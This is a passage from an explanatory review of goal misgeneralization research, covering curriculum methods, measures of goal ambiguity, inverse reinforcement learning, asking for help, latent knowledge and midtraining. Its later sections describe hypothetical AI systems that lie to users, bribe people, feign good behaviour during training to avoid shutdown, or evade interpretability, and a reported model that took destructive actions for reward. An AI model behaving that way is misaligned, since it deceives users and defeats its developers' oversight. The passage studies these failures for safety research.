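The new estimator might suit disambiguating levels well. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner may predict a reward as it gets close, much as the CoinRun network's estimate rose near the right-hand wall. When the corner turns out to be empty, the prediction drops and the level gets a high score. An unsolvable maze could cause the same drop, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. The mouse would still have to reach the displaced cheese once by luck, but it wouldn't matter how slowly it got there.

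Other recent methods replace regret. *PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters. For a small enough step in the direction that improves the policy fastest, the improvement is roughly proportional to the square of the size of that change. In tests on 12 hand-designed mazes, agents trained this way averaged a 96.4% success rate over the middle half of results, compared with 80.8% for the best older method tested.

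This score measures how much the agent is learning, not how much more reward it could get. A mouse waiting in an empty corner has high regret, but under plain REINFORCE it would learn nothing from the episode. Under PPO, the missing reward could still change the policy because the value network had predicted a reward. The score's ability to identify disambiguating levels may therefore depend on the learning algorithm.

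Another option is *learnability*, defined as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate in the level. It is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score, citing a 2024 finding by Rutherford and colleagues that two common regret estimators correlate poorly with learnability. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a related criticism that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are sparse, as they are in the cheese mazes.

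If a mouse reaches the displaced cheese in 10% of attempts at a level, that level's learnability is 0.09. An ordinary maze that the mouse solves 99% of the time scores about 0.01, so the adversary would select the disambiguating level over it. But if the mouse never reaches the cheese, the score is 0, the same as for an unsolvable maze. Selecting levels by learnability also did poorly in Mead and colleagues' key mazes.

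In their main experiments, Mead and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues measured whether agents could solve unfamiliar levels. These experiments did not test for goal misgeneralization, because they included no proxy goal that the agents might pursue instead. The key mazes come closest, since ignoring keys works in nearly every random level, but an agent that fails in them may not know how to use a key. Running the new estimators in Keys and Chests would be a more direct test, because the older sample-based estimator failed there and the oracle provides a standard for comparison.

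### Using levels without their rewards

All of these methods need a reliable reward in the disambiguating levels. ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), which Armstrong and colleagues tested in CoinRun, needs only observations from such levels.

After the usual training with the coin at the right-hand end, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly to the right and recorded the first 50 steps of each level without receiving any reward. ACE used these recordings to produce two candidate reward functions that fitted the original training data, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level.

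A person can then look at one high-scoring image for each candidate reward function and choose the image that shows the intended goal. This choice gives the agent one bit of information. After 100,000 more training steps with the chosen reward function, the agent reached the 71.70% success rate mentioned earlier, up from 59.13%. In the level where the original agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the new agent went back for the coin. A version that averaged the two candidates, with no human choice, reached 65.42%.

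Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) explain in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* how the method works for image and text classifiers. Several classifiers learn to give the correct answers on labelled data. On unlabelled data, the method finds the examples where the classifiers already disagree most and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those, leaving them free to agree on the rest. A few labels or a human choice can then identify the intended classifier.

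ACE requires assuming a minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the candidate classifiers should disagree. In tests with true shares from 10% to 100%, ACE did poorly when the assumed share was 50% and the true share was lower. Assuming 10% worked best when the true share was 10%, but performance fell as the true share rose. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, in which case none of them may match the intended goal.

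ACE therefore does not remove the need to find disambiguating levels. They were plentiful in the CoinRun experiment, since every level the agent explored had a randomly placed coin. If only one level in 10,000 had a displaced coin, 50 random levels would almost certainly contain none. An adversary would have trouble finding such levels for ACE, because it cannot calculate regret without a reward. Disagreement between the candidate reward functions could guide the search instead, but ACE would first need some disambiguating levels to produce those candidates.

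## Can goal ambiguity be measured before training?

Adversarial selection and ACE both address goal ambiguity during training. A designer could save time and money by estimating from the levels, before training, how likely an agent is to learn the wrong goal. The designer could calculate the disambiguating fraction α, the reward that following a proxy would lose across the training set, or the range of goals that fit the training data. Any of these can show that a training set is ambiguous, but no published study appears to have shown that any of them predicts how often agents misgeneralize. A basic obstacle is that two agents can train on the same data and learn different goals.

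### Counting levels and weighing them

α is the cheapest of these to calculate. For Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues only have to check where the cheese is. But α always refers to a particular proxy, so the designer has to think of the proxy first. If the cheese is the only yellow object in every maze, a training set can have an α of 10% for "go to the corner" and an α of 0 for "go to the yellow object".

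α also ignores how much reward the proxy loses. *Proxy regret* takes this into account. It is the average regret, over the training levels, of a policy π′ that is optimal for the proxy:

$$G(\pi',\Lambda_{\text{train}})=\alpha r,$$

where *r* is the policy's average regret in disambiguating levels. This is the same product that explained why training can ignore rare levels.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 mazes. The mouse always starts ten steps from the corner, any reachable cheese is also ten steps from the mouse, and γ is 0.99. Three mice run straight to the corner, so all are optimal for the proxy. If the cheese isn't there, one waits, one looks only at nearby squares, and one goes to the cheese wherever it is.

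| Number of mazes | Where the cheese is | Regret if the mouse waits | Regret if it looks nearby | Regret if it goes anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | In the corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | Behind walls on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 steps from the corner | 0.914 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 20 steps from the corner | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.166 |
| All 1,000 | Average | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

By the strict definition, α is 6%, because it excludes mazes where the cheese is walled in and no policy can be penalized for missing it. A designer who counted every maze with cheese outside the corner would get 10%. Both figures are the same for every mouse, but proxy regret ranges from 0.004 to 0.055 depending on the mouse.

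The mouse that looks nearby is the most worrying because training penalizes it only about a third as much as the mouse that waits, yet it does just as badly when the cheese is far away. If the designer moved all 60 pieces of reachable displaced cheese to within two steps of the corner, α would stay at 6%, but this mouse's regret in training would fall from 0.019 to 0.001. So a designer should calculate proxy regret for several ways of following the same proxy.

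Like the oracle estimator, this calculation is practical only in simple games. In a more complex environment, a designer could train an agent on the proxy reward and measure how much of the intended reward it collected. That would require an extra training run and would work only for proxies that the designer could write down as a reward.

### Which goals fit Alice's flights?

Instead of naming one proxy, a designer can ask which goals the training data leaves open. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a simple assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. The assistant gives each flight a score,

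$$c\times\text{cost}+s\times\text{stops}+n\times\text{night},$$

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. It searches for weights (*c*, *s*, *n*) that predict Alice's past choices, then books whichever flight scores highest. Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights.

The assistant has seen her choose twice:

| | Alice's flight | Rejected | Rejected |
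|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Cost 7, non-stop, night | Cost 4, one stop, night | Cost 8, one stop, day |
| Second choice | Cost 8, non-stop, night | Cost 5, one stop, night | Cost 7, one stop, day |

For the weights to fit, Alice's flight has to score at least as high as each flight she rejected, which gives four inequalities:

$$\begin{aligned}7c+n&\ge 4c+s+n\\ 7c+n&\ge 8c+s\\ 8c+n&\ge 5c+s+n\\ 8c+n&\ge 7c+s\end{aligned}$$

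The first and third both simplify to *s* ≤ 3*c*, which leaves three. Alice's weights satisfy all of them, but so do the weights (1, −5, 2), which favour expensive flights and night flights:

| Inequality | Alice's weights (−1, −5, −3) | Other weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| *s* ≤ 3*c* | −5 ≤ −3 | −5 ≤ 3 |
| *s* ≤ *n* − *c* | −5 ≤ −2 | −5 ≤ 1 |
| *s* ≤ *n* + *c* | −5 ≤ −4 | −5 ≤ 3 |

Both sets of weights strongly penalize stops, and avoiding a stop was enough to explain both of Alice's choices. The two sets rank flights differently when stops are not involved. Alice's weights score a non-stop day flight that costs 4 at −4 and a non-stop night flight that costs 9 at −12. The other weights score them at 4 and 11, so an assistant that had learned those weights would book the night flight, which Alice likes less.

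One more example can rule this out. Suppose the assistant sees Alice choose between two non-stop day flights that cost 4 and 7, and she takes the cheaper one. The weights must then satisfy 4*c* ≥ 7*c*, so *c* cannot be positive, and (1, −5, 2) no longer fits. The weights (−1, −5, 2) still fit, but an assistant that learned them would save Alice money and put her on night flights. To rule out those weights, the assistant would need to see her choose between two flights that differ only in the time of day.

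The size of the remaining set gives a measure of ambiguity. If each weight can be anything from −1 to 1, with all values equally likely, the shares that fit are:

| What the assistant has seen | Share of weights that fit |
|---|---|
| The two original choices | 17% |
| Also the choice that differs only in price | 3.2% |
| Also the choice that differs only in time of day | 1.2% |

About four-fifths of the weights that fit the two original choices give expensive flights a higher score, all else being equal. The third choice eliminates all of those weights.

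This measure requires a family of possible goals, though the designer does not have to think of each wrong goal separately. In this example, the family has only three features, so if Alice actually chose flights by airline, no setting of the weights could represent that.

The measure also depends on how likely the designer initially considers each goal. A designer who assumed from the start that nobody prefers to pay more would already have excluded every positive *c*, so the third choice would eliminate nothing.

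### What behaviour can reveal about a reward

The assistant's task is a small case of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. The inverse problem matters here because it concerns which goals would make the behaviour that training reinforces optimal. Several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the paper that introduced the problem in 2000 already acknowledged this, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

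Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of this ambiguity:

- *Representational*: the rewards are different ways of writing the same incentives. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, never changes which policies are optimal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include rewards that are equal in every state, since these make every policy optimal and so fit any behaviour.
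- *Experimental*: the rewards express different incentives, but the environments seen so far do not reveal the difference.

More environments can reduce only the experimental kind. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x* in a maze. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y* that lies on the way. Moving the walls reveals that it values *y* as well. In another maze, the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11. If the discount factor is 0.8 and the agent stays at whichever square it reaches, *y* must be worth at least about a fifth as much as *x*.

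Each observation narrows down the possible rewards, as each of Alice's choices does. If an agent follows an optimal policy in a known environment, the rewards that could explain the policy are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Observing the agent in several environments leaves only the rewards that satisfy the inequalities from every environment. Amin and Singh measure the volume of this remaining set, weighted by how likely each reward was before any observations.

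With complete control over the environment, an experimenter would need surprisingly few observations. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

1. Offer the agent a choice between two states, for many pairs of states at once, and keep the preferred state from each pair. Repeating this finds the state with the highest reward, and a similar knockout finds the lowest.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent reveals the state's reward relative to those two.

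Both stages halve the remaining possibilities with each round. For 100 states and accuracy to within 1% of the full reward range, the procedure takes roughly 20 environments.

A designer usually cannot change an environment so freely. When the choice is limited, for example to mazes with movable walls, Amin and Singh propose repeatedly choosing the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of possible reward functions. They tested this on 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. Choosing several mazes this way identified the rewards effectively, while the best method that observed the agent in a single maze misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average.

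The same principle could help a designer choose training levels, by favouring those where the remaining goals require different behaviour. But it treats each observation as decisive, so a single maze with displaced cheese, seen together with the best route through it, eliminates "go to the corner" as thoroughly as 100,000 such mazes would. By this measure, even an α of 0.001% would remove the ambiguity, yet agents trained by domain randomization on Cheese in the Corner still pursued the proxy goal at an α of 1%.

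The inference fails because it assumes the agent behaves optimally in every environment, whereas training stops at a policy that is only close to optimal on average. Skalse and Abate point out that any such inference depends on a model of how behaviour relates to the reward, and that a wrong model may lead to faulty conclusions. A more realistic version would keep every goal whose best policy loses no more than ε in training. "Go to the corner" would then remain possible as long as its proxy regret, α*r*, was at most ε.

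### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

A large set of remaining goals is not always a problem. If one reward function gives the mouse 1 for reaching the cheese and another gives it 10, observing behaviour can't show which is correct, but this doesn't matter because the same behaviour is optimal under both in every maze.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that a reward function *R* would produce, such as an expert's behaviour, and let *g*(*R*) be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that purpose if

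$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions. In words, any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish must lead to the same result. If even one pair leads to different results, the ambiguity can do harm.

Whether goal ambiguity becomes harmful depends on the environment where the agent is deployed. For instance, the ambiguity between "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" becomes harmful only if the cheese is no longer in the corner.

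The change between training and deployment can be small. Suppose pressing a button takes an agent to the left or right room with equal probability. One reward function gives a reward of 1 in either room. Another gives 101 in the left room and −99 in the right. Pressing the button has an average reward of 1 under both, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. If the button later leads only to the right room, pressing it gives 1 under the first reward function and −99 under the second.

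Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's possible consequences differ between two environments, then for any value, there is a reward function that fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment. The theorem applies when rewards can depend on where an action leads and the observer sees only behaviour. An agent that received the individual rewards of 101 and −99 would have more information.

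To measure harmful ambiguity, a designer would therefore need to consider training and deployment together. One way is to take a list of candidate policies, keep those that training might accept, and find the one that would do worst after deployment:

$$\max_{\pi'}\;G(\pi',\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\quad\text{such that}\quad G(\pi',\Lambda_{\text{train}})\le\varepsilon.$$

Take the three mice from the earlier example and suppose that, after deployment, the cheese is always 20 steps from the corner. If training gets within ε = 0.02 of the best return, it rules out the mouse that waits, which has a training regret of 0.055. The mouse that looks nearby has a regret of only 0.019, so it passes, but it would lose 0.914 in every maze after deployment. If ε is 0.01, only the mouse that goes anywhere remains, and the worst loss falls to 0.166. Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that the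 worst loss is more than β*C* if α is no greater than ε and the list includes every policy that is optimal for the proxy.

The designer still has to supply the list, using judgement about which goals are plausible. Including every possible policy would make the measure too pessimistic, because it would count policies that send the mouse to the cheese in ordinary mazes and make it spin on the spot in the rest. Requiring each policy to be optimal for some goal would not exclude these, since a reward that is equal everywhere makes every policy optimal.

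| Measure | What the designer has to know | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| α | A proxy | How much reward the proxy loses |
| Proxy regret | A proxy, ways of following it, and the best return in each level | Goals that nobody thought of |
| Volume of goals that fit | A family of goals and how likely each one is | How rare the deciding levels are |
| Worst regret after deployment | Candidate policies, ε and the deployment levels | Which candidate training will produce |

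### Do any of these predict misgeneralization?

Within a single game, agents generally pursued the intended goal more often as α rose, so α predicts the direction of change. Proxy regret fits those results equally well, because it rises in proportion to α if *r* stays the same. A more demanding test is whether the same value corresponds to the same risk in different games.

Rough estimates for three games suggest that it does not:

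| Game | α | Approximate proxy regret | Result of standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 1% | 0.008 | Agents still went to the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | 1% | 0.008 | Agents went to the cheese |
| CoinRun | 2% | 0.008 | Goal misgeneralization fell sharply |

The CoinRun figure counts each missed coin as a loss of 1 and is reliable only to an order of magnitude. The comparison between the two cheese games is more reliable because their training was so similar. A proxy regret of 0.008 was enough in Cheese on a Dish but not in Cheese in the Corner, so a designer could not have used the result from the first game to predict the second.

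The experiment with extra dish channels is an even closer comparison. The extra channels made misgeneralization more likely under domain randomization but didn't change α, proxy regret or the set of goals that fit, so no measure based only on levels and rewards could have predicted the difference.

A designer could include the input format in the measure, but would then have to know how the network responds to it. Even then, the measure could not predict which goal a particular agent learns, because that also depends on the random seed. It could at most predict how often each goal appears across seeds.

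Two assistants can learn different goals from the same data because they search differently among the goals that fit. Suppose that the flight-booking assistant has seen only Alice's two original choices. If it picks at random among the weights that fit, it has about an 81% chance of learning to prefer expensive flights, and each group of goals has a share of the volume exactly equal to the chance of learning a goal from it. If the assistant instead prefers weights that use as few features as possible, it could choose (0, −1, 0), which also fits both choices but penalizes stops and ignores everything else, including price.

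Neural networks also have such biases, though nobody can write them down so simply. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that thinking in terms of goal misgeneralization shows only that the intended goal and the proxy are both possible. They add that inductive biases typically make one much more likely than the other. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that if the states an agent can reach in training and deployment are very different, the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

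### Measuring the learner as well

Two studies from 2026 include the learner in the calculation. Brown and Young's latent policy gradients model comes closest to predicting which goal an agent will learn. Its table of feature saliences effectively measures the network's inductive bias.

The model also predicted well for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. In one test, Brown and Young fitted it only to agents that had trained with a single object in the maze, then predicted the preferences of agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object. When the goal was a red cross and the other object was a red diamond, for instance, the mazes would have penalized an agent for seeking anything red. The test is therefore related to predicting the effect of disambiguating levels. But the second object was present throughout a stage of training, so the test did not measure what would happen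 if it appeared in only 1% of mazes.

The predictions relied on saliences that Brown and Young estimated from hundreds of agents they had already trained. A designer using a different type of network would probably have to estimate the saliences again.

Elliott and colleagues also take the learner into account. Their formula for when an idealized learner gives up a proxy divides the difference in complexity between the two policies by the proxy regret. A designer could calculate the proxy regret from the levels alone, but the difference in complexity depends on the network, so the same proxy regret can go with a short proxy stage in one game and a long one in another. The formula is not yet usable as a forecast, because its predicted timing was wrong by a factor of thousands in their own gridworld, and they estimated the complexities from networks that had already been trained.

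For now, small trial runs are probably a better guide than any formula. A designer could use a little compute to train a few agents at several values of α, test them on disambiguating levels, and see where the dose-response curve begins to rise. The trials would need the same network, input format and algorithm as the full run, since changing the input format alone shifted the curve in Cheese on a Dish. Agents in that game also abandoned the proxy at a lower α when they trained for longer, so the trials would need a similar number of training steps, which limits how much compute they can save.

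Trial runs still test only the proxies that the designer thinks of. Shah and colleagues suggest estimating how often features that never change in training lead to goal misgeneralization when they vary at test time. Designers could use this estimate as a base rate for proxies that nobody has identified. Existing experiments cannot provide it, because researchers designed many of them to produce the failure.

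## Which proxies can no feasible diversity rule out?

Nearly every remedy so far needs levels in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, and a correct reward in those levels. A designer may lack one or the other for three reasons:

- *No available level is disambiguating.* A model might do its task well only because it knows that its developers could otherwise shut it down. They have that power throughout training, so it does well in every training level.
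- *Disambiguating levels exist, but the designer cannot produce them in training.* The designer may not have thought of them, they may be too dangerous to try, or they may depend on events that have not happened yet. For example, nobody training a scheduling assistant in 2018 had records of how people made plans during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- *The designer can produce the levels, but the reward in them is wrong.* If a program rewards the mouse whenever it reaches the corner, the reward is right until someone moves the cheese.

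### Features that never change in training

The scheduling assistant is a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues. Before the pandemic, its user Alice always met her friends in restaurants. The assistant could have learned "arrange meetings where Alice prefers" or "arrange meetings in restaurants", since her requests were consistent with both. During the pandemic she asks for a video call. An assistant with the restaurant goal tries to talk her out of it, and when she mentions the risk of illness, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID. It understands what she wants and is good at persuasion, so this is not a capability failure.

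A designer could have written practice requests for video calls before the pandemic, but only by foreseeing the need for them. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. For instance, there is no major world war, and quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. An AI system's goal could depend on any of these features without reducing the reward it receives in training. They also worry about chain reactions, in which one change makes a few AI systems fail and those failures change the world further.

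Varying each feature independently at random would break its link with the goal. This would take far fewer levels than covering every combination of features, since fifty features with two possible values each have about 10^15 combinations. However, it works only for features that the designer has listed and can simulate. For example, random edits to a maze can move the cheese because its position is already a variable in the maze generator.

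Some situations distinguish the intended goal from a proxy only once the agent is capable enough. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding assistant whose goal is to get people to click "merge" on its code. At first, the best way to do that is to write useful code. Once the assistant can hack into financial systems, it can bribe people to click instead. They consider the story implausible as written, but it shows why a designer cannot include some of these situations in training. They are still in the future, and letting a model commit a serious crime in order to penalize it would be too dangerous.

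### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention that if no level available before deployment distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy, the agent could hand control to a person when it meets a situation that does.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help. They trained the agent with the coin always at the right, and the expert, a second agent, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. When it was unsure what to do, according to one of five measures based on its action probabilities, it asked for help and the expert chose the action for it.

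The agent collected more coins with each of the five measures than it did without help. But it mostly asked for help when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking just as often but at random moments worked significantly better. A method that looked for unusual observations did only about as well as asking at random.

To find out why, the researchers trained two more policies on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The policy that saw the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the first agent's internal features called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), mainly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the first agent's features probably did not represent the coin. If so, the agent could not have detected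 that the coin had moved.

Shah and colleagues suggest a different trigger, in which training keeps many models that all fit the data and the system defers to people whenever those models disagree. But if the system acts only when the models are unanimous, it may ask people too often to be useful. If it averages them instead, the result depends heavily on how likely the designer considered each one beforehand. And if every model has learned the proxy, there is no disagreement to detect.

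*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a version of this idea to robots. The robot keeps a probability for each possible set of reward weights, identifies which relevant features the human demonstrations left underspecified, and asks about those. This should take fewer questions than asking about everything, but the robot starts from a list of candidate features, so it would not ask about an unlisted one.

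No method has yet solved the problem of when an agent should ask an expert for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments. The agents trained without an expert, then had to decide when to hand over control to one in unfamiliar tasks. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than the best possible policy.

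Asking for help also has a theoretical guarantee. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that cannot tell, without help, which of two untried actions leads to permanently high reward and which to permanently low reward. They prove that an agent with a mentor can avoid such traps and perform nearly as well as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

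The agent needs a measure of how similar two situations are, so that it can ask when a situation is unlike anything it has met. A poor measure would bring back the CoinRun problem, since a level with a displaced coin differs from an ordinary one by only a few pixels. The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the bound on total regret over *T* steps grows as

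$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

Cutting the bound on average regret by a factor of ten then takes 10^(2*n*+2) times as many steps. That is 10,000 times as many when *n* is 1 and 10^22 times as many when *n* is 10.

A capable mentor may also be too expensive to keep available, as Liaw and Plaut (2025) note in *Learning When Not to Learn*. They study agents that do nothing in unfamiliar situations instead of asking a mentor for help. This approach helps only where doing nothing is safe.

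### When the reward is wrong in the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in disambiguating levels. Suppose instead that a share *q* of those levels reward the mouse for reaching the corner, and the rest reward it for reaching the cheese. Ignoring discounting, disambiguating levels then add α(1 − *q*) to the average return of a mouse that seeks the cheese and α*q* to that of a mouse that seeks the corner. When *q* is greater than one half, raising α increases the average-return advantage of the proxy, seeking the corner.

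Adversarial selection could start to fail at a much lower *q*. When a mouse has learned to seek the cheese, its estimated regret is highest in the levels with the wrong reward, so the adversary would keep replaying them. Nobody has tested this in the gridworlds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels instead of trusting the reward there.

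One response is to tell the model how good its training feedback is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) gave a language model one-digit addition problems with a user's proposed answer and asked whether the answer was right. The reward for correcting a wrong answer was always 1. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was meant to be, so some evaluators rewarded flattery more than accuracy. Each prompt described the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers gave the model prompts describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, which had not appeared in training.

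The model then agreed with wrong answers 22% of the time, compared with 48% for models trained without the descriptions. Shuffling the descriptions removed the benefit, so the extra text alone did not explain the improvement. But the method failed in three of the nine training runs, and it depends on the designer knowing when the reward is unreliable.

In a second experiment, the same method raised the even-handedness score of a model trained on politically slanted articles from 50% to 65%. The model had scored 82% before that training, so the method recovered only part of the loss. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a related technique, in which training prompts ask for an unwanted trait so that the model shows less of it when later prompts don't ask for it.

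### Knowledge that nobody can check

Sometimes the reward is unreliable because the person giving it does not know the right answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers have the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about rainfall. But the reports do not mention sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about it. The system may still be able to work out how sunny it was, perhaps better than they can.

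Here, *latent knowledge* means information an AI system has about variables that the people questioning it cannot observe directly. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of training a system to report this knowledge honestly.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. A football referee misled by a linesman's mistake can give an honest decision that is wrong. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information to determine the answer. Rewarding correct answers therefore looks like a good way to train for honesty, but developers can only reward answers they believe are correct.

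Suppose a model learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using an engineer's labels. The intended goal is to report the truth. The proxy is to predict what the engineer would say, and the paper calls an agent that does this an *evaluation simulator*. This is how the two would score on 1,000 pieces of code:

| Training set | Reports the truth | Predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer judges all 1,000 correctly | 1,000 | 1,000 |
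| Ten contain subtle bugs that the engineer misses | 990 | 1,000 |
| A better tool labels those ten correctly | 1,000 | 990 |

Training cannot distinguish the two goals if the designer leaves out the difficult code, and it favours the proxy if the designer includes that code with the engineer's labels. The paper proves that when an agent can predict the evaluator's mistakes, every agent that is optimal in training is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do not necessarily have this effect, because the agent cannot predict them.

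A better tool rules out predicting the engineer. But a model that predicts the tool's output would also score 1,000, and it would go wrong on any code the tool misjudges. Shah and colleagues suggest using other AI models to help evaluate answers. This can rule out more proxies but may not rule out all of them.

### The impossibility result

The paper calls the situation in the first row *goal-environment ambiguity*. Let *S* be the set of level distributions available for training, and let *U* and *Ũ* be two reward functions. The training environment is ambiguous between them if, for every distribution σ in *S*,

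$$\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U]=\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U].$$

In words, the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. Suppose also that somewhere outside *S*, every policy that is optimal for *Ũ* does very badly under *U*. The paper's Lemma 1 states that if training may return any agent that is optimal for *U* on *S*, it may return one that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof is short:

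1. Take an agent that is optimal for *Ũ* everywhere, in training and outside it.
2. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for *U* in training, so training may return it.
3. Outside training, where the two goals diverge, it competently pursues *Ũ* and does very badly under *U*.

For the mouse, this adds little to Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Theorem 1, which already covers perfect optimization with no disambiguating levels. It matters because it also applies to the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training but wrong elsewhere, "report the truth" and "agree with the evaluator" are different goals that training can't distinguish. Training may therefore produce an evaluation simulator even though every reward was correct.

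The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty. Training could still produce an honest agent, and the theorem does not give the probability of a dishonest one. Several of its simplifications make the developers' task easier, including the assumptions that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables.

Two other assumptions matter more for finding a remedy. The theorem assumes that training is *indifferent*, meaning that it could, as far as the developers know, return any agent that is optimal in training. It also assumes that training depends only on the agent's behaviour. Developers might escape the result by making training more likely to return some of these agents than others, or by examining what happens inside the network.

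### Changing the inductive bias

Real training has inductive biases that favour some goals over others. Developers can try to shape these biases in a language model by *midtraining* it on many documents about the intended values before it learns from examples of the task. Anthropic illustrates this with two models trained on identical examples of cheese preferences. One was first trained on documents that explained such preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Each model generalized to the value in its own documents.

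Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust this is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models assigned crews to trading ships in a fictional world, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter that ignores cost. Each model first read documents about one of these motives, then trained on 8,192 examples where both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the models usually acted on the one they had read about. The model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

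The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. These few disambiguating examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. That is encouraging if the examples are right, but a few wrongly rewarded ones could undo the midtraining just as easily. In ordinary conversation, the model that had mostly abandoned the charter still endorsed it about as often as the one that followed it, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

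Midtraining also had less effect where no example showed the right behaviour. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, the larger of two models followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. The smaller model followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26%. In another test, the documents raised charter-following by 34% when used before training on examples, but by only 8% when used before reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, and Baines and colleagues, who used public methods, expect that AI companies have better ones.

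### A model that behaves well only in training

Shah and colleagues describe two highly capable models. One performs its task as intended. The other pursues a different goal but also performs the task, because it knows its developers may shut it down if it acts badly. The two behave identically in training, so a correct reward scores them the same.

More training levels do not help, because the second model behaves well in all of them. Adversarial selection does not help either, because the model has no regret in any level the adversary can produce. The guarantee for minimax training covers only those levels, which do not include situations where the developers have really lost control. The developers could stage such a situation, but that would work only if the model failed to recognize it as staged.

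The example is hypothetical, but some real models have looked safer in conversation than they were in action. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a model trained to seek reward took destructive actions to get it, yet seemed no different from an ordinary model in chat-based tests.

### Inspecting the network's computation

Unlike the mouse, the deceptive model must in some sense represent the fact that its developers want something else, because it has to hide its own goal. Shah and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which analyse a network's internal computation, to find such knowledge and penalize models that act against it. They warn that this could instead produce a model that also evades these methods.

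Finding knowledge inside a model does not show which goal the model pursues. The maze network described earlier tracked the position of the cheese but still often ran to the corner. Baines and colleagues read the written reasoning of a model that had studied the charter. The model often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

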